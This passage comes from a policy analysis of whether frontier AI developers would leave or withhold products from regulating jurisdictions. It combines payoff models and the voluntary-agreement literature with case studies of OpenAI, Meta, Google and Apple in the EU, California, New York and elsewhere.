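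Companies would also pay a significant part of these costs only once. After a company has written its documentation and built its testing team, leaving saves it only the yearly expense of maintaining them. Its threat to leave is therefore most credible before the law takes effect, when legislators are also most likely to be listening.

Withholding a product becomes attractive sooner than leaving the market. Suppose one new product earns 400 million, a third of the company's European profit. Once compliance costs for that product exceed 400 million, the company does better to keep it out of Europe, but leaving entirely would also lose the 800 million earned by its other products. Officials should take a threat to hold back a product more seriously than a threat to leave, and should expect most actual withdrawals to be of that kind.

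### Why moving headquarters does not help

A company that dislikes a law sometimes threatens to move its head office. The threat works against laws that apply where the work is done, such as a payroll tax or a ban on running large data centres, because the company can move the taxed or banned activity too. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models instead apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which *Article 2*, from an annotated edition of the Act, defines as first making it available there.

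In the model, moving doesn't change M or C. The company still earns 1,200 million in Europe and pays to comply, but it also has to pay for the move. Moving might make a fine harder to collect if the company kept no money or property in the EU, but the Commission could still stop the sales.

Moving can help a company avoid a government's rules on training models in its territory, because the company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Christiano had this worry about a pause confined to the West. But the company might still have to meet the conditions on sales in the country it left.

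### Why voluntary access is different

When a developer voluntarily shares its unreleased models with testers, M doesn't affect whether it continues, because it keeps its customers either way. Its decision depends only on the burden and benefits of sharing and the bad publicity from stopping.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that sharing costs the company 5 million a year, brings benefits worth 4 million and avoids bad publicity that would cost it 3 million. Sharing leaves it 1 million worse off, but stopping would leave it 3 million worse off, so it continues. If officials then ask for more and the cost rises to 8 million, sharing would leave it 4 million worse off, so it stops. An extra 3 million is enough to end this arrangement, while in the European example the cost of compliance would have to rise by more than a billion before leaving became the better option.

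A new law could also weaken voluntary sharing even when no company has made a threat. If officials could use what a developer tells them informally as evidence against it, the developer's lawyers would advise it to say less. A government can reduce this risk by barring its testers from passing voluntary disclosures to the people who impose fines, which is one argument for keeping a testing institute separate from a regulator.

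Withdrawal is not a good way to punish a government for an unrelated law. If Britain required incident reports, a company that responded by cutting off the AI Security Institute would lose the benefits of sharing with it and would still have to file the reports. The company would gain only if its withdrawal made Parliament change its mind or made other countries hesitate to pass similar laws.

### Exit and voice

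The best-known terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers take complaints more seriously from people who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively may leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries and no longer complained.

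For developers, voice means lobbying, answering consultations and helping to draft codes. A company that leaves loses much of its voice because it no longer has local staff or customers who would miss its service. Exit is therefore most useful to a developer while it is only a possibility. That possibility also gives the government a reason to bargain. When a large developer leaves, it loses its profit there and the country's users lose its service, so both sides usually prefer a deal. The threat affects how they divide the benefit of the company staying, and a government can make concessions on details without believing that the company would leave.

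In later work on the state, Hirschman discussed how owners of movable wealth can restrain a government by threatening to move that wealth abroad. AI developers are only partly comparable, because they can move their staff, servers and legal seat but not their European customers.

### Agreements made under threat of a law

The withdrawal claim predicts that much stricter demands will reduce cooperation. Environmental economists have studied a similar situation since the 1990s, with polluters in place of AI companies, and their best-known model suggests the opposite. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) analyses a regulator who offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while the legislature may pass a law if they fail to agree. With a single firm, some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the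 law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the firm may even agree to the ideal amount, although the model doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a law would require 10 units of safety work, and the work costs the company the square of the number of units, so 10 units cost 100. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is 50, and it will accept a voluntary agreement of up to about 7 units, which also cost about 50. The regulator can expect an average of 5 units from the legislature, so both sides gain from an agreement between 5 and about 7. If the law's chance of passing rises to 80%, the range becomes 8 to about 9. The company will accept more work than the legislature would require on average because an agreement removes the risk of having to do all 10 units at a cost of 100.

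The result depends on several assumptions. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) points out that Segerson and Miceli take the chance of a law as given. In reality, companies try to change it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the chance instead depends on a contest between lobbies. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise the chance by working harder for the law, and a company can do some safety work early to make that effort seem less worthwhile. This early work makes society worse off if the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, and better off if the regulator can only legislate. Published safety policies could have the same effect on AI laws, although Fleckinger and Glachant find that early work makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can influence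 how strict the law is but not how likely it is.

The basic model also has only one firm, which keeps its promises and obeys the law if one passes. Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement is less likely with several firms, because each would like the others to do the work that prevents the law. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) found that the firm most opposed to controls essentially decides the outcome, which supports the earlier objection to letting the least willing developer set the standard. But free-riding need not prevent an agreement. In a two-firm example in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson 2003), one firm stays out and the other still meets the whole target, because the threatened tax would cost it more.

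Whether companies would obey the law matters most for AI. A company won't spend more to avoid a law than its cheapest response to that law would cost, and the cheapest response may be to disobey. In the European example with compliance costs of 300 million, the company expects to lose 60 million by disobeying, so it would not sign a voluntary agreement costing 200 million to avoid the law. A government that wants the threat of legislation to improve voluntary cooperation therefore needs companies to believe it would enforce the legislation.

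Evidence from pollution control broadly suggests that the threat of regulation matters. The research summary *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation brought significant cuts. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raised the less hopeful possibility that governments use voluntary programmes as weak substitutes when political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. A company that knows this has little to fear from refusing. Factories also differ from AI developers because a regulator can measure emissions from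 outside but depends on the developer for much of what it knows about a model.

### When leaving could pay

Leaving looked foolish in the worked example partly because the example assumed a large market, a law that imposes costs only within that market, and no bargaining gain. Real cases can differ on each point.

Some demands affect a company's business worldwide. A company can show a warning only to a chatbot's European users, but it can't easily limit a rule about how it trains a model to Europe, because it usually sells the same model everywhere. The invented company earns 4,800 million a year outside the EU. If a European rule delayed or weakened its products everywhere and cost it a quarter of that, the loss would equal its entire European profit, and any further compliance cost would make leaving more profitable than complying. The company would first look for a way to separate the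 markets, perhaps by releasing each model elsewhere and bringing it to Europe later. Leaving becomes a serious option when separation is impossible or costs more than Europe is worth.

In a small market, complying may cost more than the profit at stake, because testing a model costs about the same however few people buy it. Suppose a country supplies 2% of the company's sales, so that M is 120 million. Complying with a rule that costs 50 million leaves 70 million of profit, but complying with one that costs 150 million makes a loss. The company would then do better to disobey than to leave if it faced a 10% chance of a 600 million fine, but not if the chance exceeded 20%. Britain is a much more valuable market than this but much smaller than the EU, and British ministers have more reason than the Commission to ask what a rule would cost.

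A company is more likely to leave a small market if it fears that other countries will copy the rule. If two more countries would copy it, at a cost of 50 million each, and leaving would certainly stop them, the company would save 100 million by giving up a market where complying earns it 70 million. If leaving had only an even chance of stopping them, the expected saving would fall to 50 million and the company would stay. In the EU example, leaving would have to prevent more than 23 such copies to be worthwhile. These figures probably overstate the cost of precedent, because a company can often reuse a test built for one country in the next, unless each country insists on its own method. Leaving might also lead other governments to conclude that they can do without the company.

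Backing from a company's home government can change all of these figures. The US government might threaten tariffs on a country that enforced its law against an American developer. If the developer's departure prompted that threat, the bargaining gain could be large enough to make leaving worthwhile. More often, the threat would make enforcement less likely, so the company would benefit from staying and disobeying. If pressure cut the chance of a fine in the European example from 10% to 2%, disobeying would yield 1,188 million, more than complying does even at the lowest cost in the table. A home government could also forbid its companies to give unreleased models to foreign testers. The decision would then no longer depend on the company's own costs and profits, and the foreign regulator would have to negotiate with that government instead.

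## Threats to leave Europe and California

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said that the company might have to leave the European Union. OpenAI later opposed a California safety bill, partly by warning that talented people would leave the state, and in 2025 a newspaper reported that its executives had discussed leaving California. The company still operates in both places, but the warnings may have worked, because officials may soften a law to prevent a departure that was never going to happen. It would take different evidence to show that the company was ready to leave than to show that officials made concessions because they feared it would.

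### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act, 2023

In spring 2023, EU lawmakers were still writing the AI Act. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, applied to "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. Developers would have to manage risks, keep detailed technical records and pass an assessment before selling these systems. Large models like GPT-4 might have counted as high-risk under the draft, and OpenAI objected that general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023) reports that another proposal would have made companies disclose whether they had trained their systems on copyrighted material.

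On 24 May, after a panel discussion in London, Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." Perrigo, who first reported the remark, wrote that Altman also said OpenAI would try to comply, that the law was "not inherently flawed" and that there were "technical limits to what's possible". Altman was threatening to leave if OpenAI could not meet the requirements, which is narrower than threatening to leave if they cost too much. But in these remarks he named no particular requirement that OpenAI could not meet, so nobody outside the company could judge how likely that was.

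Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered the next day. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he tweeted, according to AFP. He also told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained", and he promoted his proposed voluntary pact to cover the period before the law was ready. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested nearly $10 billion in OpenAI, said he was optimistic that the final Act would be an acceptable compromise.

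On 26 May, two days after making the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe* reports that on the same trip he was looking for a site for a European office and said he wanted it to do research and engineering rather than regulatory work.

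OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London that year, and its first EU office in Dublin a few months later. In October 2024 it announced offices in Paris and Brussels (The Next Web, 2024), and it later chose Munich for its first German office. *FDI of the Month August 2026* (Chaudot, 2026) describes the opening of OpenAI's EU headquarters in Dublin, where more than 100 people already worked and the company planned 250 more jobs over two years. That announcement came within weeks of the Commission gaining enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A company doesn't need local offices to sell a chatbot, so opening this many suggests that OpenAI expected to stay.

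The final Act, adopted in 2024, gives general-purpose models their own duties and doesn't treat them as high-risk merely because a customer could use them for something risky. This was the main change OpenAI wanted, but the timing makes Altman's threat an unlikely cause. The member states' version of December 2022 would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. On 11 May 2023, thirteen days before Altman spoke, Parliament's lead committees instead approved a separate list of duties for what they called foundation models. Altman seems to have known that the rules were likely to change. He told Reuters that the current draft would be overregulating, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

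Governments also pushed in the same direction for their own reasons. In November 2023, six months after Altman had dropped his threat, France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for generative AI, according to Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would rival OpenAI, and all three governments had much more power over the text than Altman did.

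### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the attorney general could have sued to enforce this. The bill reached the third level of the strictness scale and came close to the fourth.

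In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, objected to the bill mainly on the grounds that frontier AI raises national security questions, which the federal government should handle. He added that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". For the claim that companies might go too, he cited Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that they would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Kwon did not write that OpenAI would do either. He was predicting what others would do, so the letter contained no threat that OpenAI could later fail to carry out.

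Wiener replied that the warning made no sense because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had predicted a similar exodus over the state's data privacy law, and it had not happened. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers also called the fear of an exodus contrived and recalled OpenAI's earlier warning about Europe. They argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily, and that the main difference was that the state could enforce it.

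Wiener answers Lofgren's first prediction better than her second. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company from the bill. Withholding a model from Californians might have, but the company would have given up customers in a state whose economy is larger than those of most countries.

The other frontier developers disagreed about the bill:

- Google and Meta opposed it. Meta, which lets others download many of its models, objected that the bill would discourage open release by making developers answer for what other people did with their models.
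- Anthropic first asked for changes. After Wiener made some of them in mid-August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. He sent that letter on the same day as OpenAI's.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, and called it a tough call.

Musk supported the safety bill, though he was the only person in this group who was actually moving companies out of California. A month earlier he had announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X out of the state, citing a new law about what schools must tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. His case counts against treating headquarters moves as a response to AI safety rules.

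The August amendments had already softened the bill's demands by the time Kwon wrote. They dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. These changes followed requests from Anthropic in particular. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Assembly then passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9.

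Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

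None of these reasons is a fear that companies would leave. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well be right to act alone if Congress did not. He still seems to have worried about the industry. He opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned that the bill could curtail innovation. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he was concerned about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation had also urged him to veto the bill. He could have wanted to protect the industry without believing that any particular company would leave.

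Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Because the bill never became law, nobody learned whether a developer would have withheld a model in response. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters in California.

### The review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

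The next report about leaving arose from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2024 it wanted to turn its business into a company that could give investors ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both have a duty to protect charitable assets, and either could have sued to stop the plan.

OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions still wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. Investors had made about $19 billion of OpenAI's funding conditional on the restructuring.

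In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California as a "last-ditch" option if the state blocked the plan. SFist (2025) noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a company spokesperson denied that OpenAI was considering a move. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had no plans to leave, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The evidence supports the claim that someone at OpenAI raised the idea, but not that the company decided to leave or openly threatened to.

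Leaving California would probably not have solved OpenAI's problem. California's attorney general supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI was already one of them. To escape this supervision, the nonprofit would have had to move its charitable assets and its business as well as its head office, and Delaware's attorney general could still have objected. The company was also spending millions on new offices in San Francisco.

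In an August 2025 letter about state safety rules, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, reminded Newsom that the AI sector was adding billions of dollars to the state budget (Lehane, 2025). *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path* (Malik) summarizes a later Wall Street Journal account in which OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, a subtle hint about what the state would lose if the company left. But in October Altman called Bonta and reportedly told him that OpenAI would neither leave nor sue if he blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to file a lawsuit but dropped the plan after the two sides agreed on terms.

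OpenAI signed those terms on 27 October. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these commitments, among others:

- The nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
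- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit will give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of California, and will pay for outside experts to review such changes.
- Both headquarters will stay in California, subject to the directors' legal duties under Delaware law.

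Delaware obtained similar commitments, including one that at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The agreement is hard to place on the strictness scale. The power to halt a release looks like the fourth level, but a committee of OpenAI's own board holds it, and no public authority can order the committee to use it. The committee already had this power, so the agreement mainly makes it harder to remove quietly. The state itself gained information, which is the second level. OpenAI's promise to stay is similarly modest, because its directors can decide that their duties require a move, and the state then gets three weeks' warning.

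Critics thought the deal was too lenient on OpenAI. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) pointed to unanswered questions about how the nonprofit, which holds about 26% of the business, would keep its independence. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to reopen the deal in light of evidence from a trial between Musk and Altman. But the deal was considerably stricter than OpenAI's original proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether, and OpenAI accepted it without leaving the state.

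### New York's RAISE Act

Warnings about withdrawal came up again in 2025, this time mostly from trade groups, when New York legislators were debating the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Several of the groups wrote in a joint letter that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here", as reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, warned that the act would drive businesses out of the state. OpenAI, Google and Meta had not commented publicly on the bill when it passed in June, according to The Decoder.

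A trade group's warning is weaker evidence than a company's, because the group has no model to withhold and loses nothing if it is wrong. According to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the act, responded that he was "very confident" companies had no economic reason to keep their models out of New York, which has the third-largest economy of any state. He did not want to rule out "political pettiness", however.

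Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to scale it back in 2026. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) attributes her request for changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The warnings may have helped, but the industry also made several other arguments, including the cost to small companies. The act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet given any developer a reason to act on the prediction.

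### What the threats achieved

No frontier developer has followed through on these warnings by ending its business in the EU, California or New York. The evidence that any intended to leave was weak. Altman was choosing an office site while he talked of leaving, Kwon wrote about what others would do, and the 2025 report cited unnamed sources, and the company contradicted them.

OpenAI never faced the demands it had objected to, because the final AI Act did not make its models high-risk and SB 1047 never became law. Staying under a milder rule doesn't show that a company would have stayed under the stricter one. This argument for believing the warnings is weaker for Europe than for California, because the Act that OpenAI accepted still lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the market. The earlier comparison of payoffs suggested that leaving a market of that size would be a company's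 best choice only if compliance costs were very high.

The evidence that the threats changed anything in Europe is weak, because Parliament's committees had acted before the threats and Breton publicly refused to give way. Their effect on Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is harder to judge. Newsom clearly cared about the state's AI industry, and OpenAI's warning was part of a wider economic case that members of his own party were also making. His stated reasons were about the bill's design, but politicians don't always give their real reasons, and someone would need his private correspondence to tell whether he had.

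The clearest sign of influence is from 2025, when the first commitment in Bonta's agreement with OpenAI was about the location of two headquarters, which has little to do with protecting charitable assets. The mayor of San Francisco had also called Bonta to stress that OpenAI remained in the city. State officials evidently valued the company's presence, and OpenAI could offer to stay in return for approval. Bonta might have held out for tougher safety terms if he had not valued it. But before he settled, Altman had told him that OpenAI would stay whatever he decided, so the company was no longer threatening to leave.

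All of these warnings were about leaving a market or moving a head office. Nobody at OpenAI threatened to stop sharing models with government testers, although doing so would have hurt the company much less. In August 2024, CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in the same week that SB 1047 cleared the legislature. OpenAI was fighting a strict demand from California while expanding its voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It may even have cooperated because of the bill, since a working federal arrangement supported Kwon's argument that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict this kind of cooperation when a law is likely. The episode doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated California's own testers, because the state had none.

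California made a much harsher demand on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson did not suggest that OpenAI might leave the state. However, a company facing a judge has good reason to sound cooperative, and the court has not yet ordered anything that would test OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

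## Services that companies did withdraw

No frontier developer has left Europe or California, but AI companies have held products back from the EU, and technology companies in other fields have shut down services rather than accept a government's terms. These cases are the best evidence for the claim that developers would withdraw. In almost all of them, the company withheld one product and kept the rest of its business in the country, as expected from the earlier comparison of payoffs.

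### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited the leak, doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for using the data, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). It had little choice, because it could hardly run the chatbot for Italians without processing their data.

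The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order on 12 April. As Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out, OpenAI had until the end of the month to do the following:

- explain on its website how it uses personal data, and show Italians the explanation before they register
- ask users to declare that they are adults
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", a ground that allows some uses of data without consent
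- let people, including those who have never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted

Two further demands had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and, by 30 September, introduce an age verification system that did more than ask users their age.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, lists the new privacy information, an objection form for users across the EU and an age check at sign-up. OpenAI applied its changes throughout Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. A single national regulator had used a power from the top of the strictness scale, and OpenAI met its terms in more countries than it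 had to. But OpenAI could meet those terms with notices, forms and a button, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done if the Garante had demanded a retrained model.

OpenAI complied less readily with the other demands. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million for several alleged breaches, including a failure to carry out the information campaign. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the Irish regulator had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, when it recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. OpenAI escaped the fine by establishing itself inside the EU, whereas the withdrawal claim predicts that it would leave.

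When the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled Italians' data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante blocked its chatbot, and the block was still in force more than a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). This is the AI case closest to the claim that developers would withdraw, since DeepSeek accepted exclusion rather than engage with the regulator. However, DeepSeek gave its models away for anyone to download and had no offices or large customer base in Italy to protect.

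### Meta's models and European data

In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, persuaded the company to pause a plan to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta then postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI, saying that it would be second-rate for Europeans without those posts.

A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would also keep its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Axios reported that the difficulty was data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose data protection law is nearly identical, so its complaint must have been about how EU regulators would apply the law or how long they would take to decide.

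Meta distributed its Llama models as free downloads, so it could exclude Europeans only through the licence. The terms for the first multimodal versions, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use the text-only versions. Every Llama 4 model, however, handled images, so when the family came out in April 2025 the same terms shut EU developers out of all of it. The terms did allow Europeans to use products that other companies had built with the models, so an American firm could sell a Llama 4 chatbot in Germany that a German competitor could not legally build.

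This withdrawal cost Meta very little, because Meta charged nothing for the models. It also gave the company some leverage with regulators. In the week before the September release, Meta and other companies published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on multimodal AI unless regulators made clearer and more consistent decisions about training data.

European regulators agreed on a common opinion in December 2024, Meta AI became available in the EU in March 2025, and Meta began training on European posts that May. By then it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details. The Cross-Border Data Forum judges that the final conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original plan, but Meta did get what it had wanted most, which was to use the posts without asking each user for consent.

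In a similar case, the Irish regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to stop permanently and kept offering Grok in Europe.

### Late launches

More often, a company launches a product elsewhere and brings it to the EU some months later. The table leaves out the cases already described, except for Meta AI.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Rule publicly tied to the delay |
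|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | None known |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| OpenAI's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | None known |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None known |
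| Meta's Muse agent | September 2026 | December 2026 | None known |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | With iOS 27, 2026 | Not by early October 2026 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Dots agents, for individual subscribers | September 2026 | December 2026 | None known |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet agent | October 2026 (preview) | Not by 3 December 2026 | None known |

Bard's EU launch is the clearest case of a regulator causing a delay. Google planned to launch it there in June 2023, but the Irish regulator objected that it had received too little information about privacy. Google supplied more information, added privacy controls and launched a month later.

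The two most prominent agents of 2026, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, both reached Europe in December. Muse launched in the United States on 8 September, then in Canada, in Britain in November and in the EU on 7 December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). This looks like an ordinary staged launch, and GeekRadar's detailed *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) doesn't attribute the wait to any rule. GeekRadar reports that Meta may use many Muse conversations to improve its models unless the user switches off a setting. European limits on training data evidently no longer deter Meta as they did in 2024.

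OpenAI's delay with Dots is more informative because it depended on the type of subscription. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that at the launch on 29 September, individual Pro subscribers in the EU, Britain and Switzerland could not use the agents, but Business Premium customers could use them everywhere. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply whoever the customer is, so they can't explain why OpenAI served European businesses but not European consumers. Data protection or consumer law might, or OpenAI may have wanted a smaller first group. It opened Dots to individual subscribers in all these countries on 2 December. Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026) reports that purchases through the linked payment service are still limited to the United States, but that limit is not specific to Europe.

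Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports that Claude Duet had not reached European consumers by 3 December. Anthropic had released it only as a research preview six weeks earlier, so its absence is weak evidence of anything. Companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons. For instance, ChatGPT's advertisements came to 31 European countries in August 2026 after six months of tests in the United States, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026).

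Apple isn't a frontier developer, but it is the company most openly withholding an AI product from Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Apple to let rivals' products work with the iPhone on similar terms to its own. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that officials rejected every proposal it made for launching Siri AI under the Act. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (ABC News, 2026) describes the EU as blaming Apple, and *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (ifun.de, 2026), a German article, mentions critics who see a deliberate attempt to pressure Brussels. Talks had stalled by early October, according to *Apple-KI* (Heute, 2026). Apple also blamed the Act for an earlier delay, which ended after five months with the Act still in force.

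### Withdrawals outside AI

Search engines and social networks have had more time to quarrel with governments, and some of their withdrawals have lasted for years.

| Case | What the government demanded | Value of the service to the company | How long it lasted | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search in mainland China, 2010 | Censor search results | A few hundred million dollars a year, of nearly $24 billion worldwide | Permanent so far | Neither |
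| Google News in Spain, 2014 | Pay publishers for showing extracts, with no right for publishers to waive the fee | No advertising on the service | Seven and a half years | Spain |
| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, 2023 | Negotiate payments to news publishers | Less than 3% of what users saw in their Facebook feeds, according to Meta | Still in place after two years | Neither |
| X in Brazil, 2024 | Block certain accounts, pay fines and appoint a legal representative | More than 20 million users | Under six weeks | X |
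| Political advertising on Google and Meta in the EU, 2025 | Label the ads, disclose who paid and how they were targeted, and get explicit consent to target people with their data | A very small share of advertising revenue | No end date | Neither |

Google's withdrawal of Google News from Spain ended about as well as a company could hope. Spanish newspaper publishers had lobbied for the compulsory fee that led to the closure, but when Google announced it, their association asked the government to prevent it. In 2021 Spain replaced the fee with individual negotiation by publishers, as part of applying a new EU copyright directive, and Google News returned in June 2022. The directive gave Spain a reason to change its law anyway, so Google's absence may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

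Google censored its Chinese search engine for four years, then stopped in 2010. In January of that year it disclosed that hackers had attacked it from China, partly to get into the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it would no longer filter results. In March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China did not change its rules, and the local search engine Baidu took most of the market. Years later Google worked on a censored search engine for China but abandoned it after protests by its staff and by politicians.

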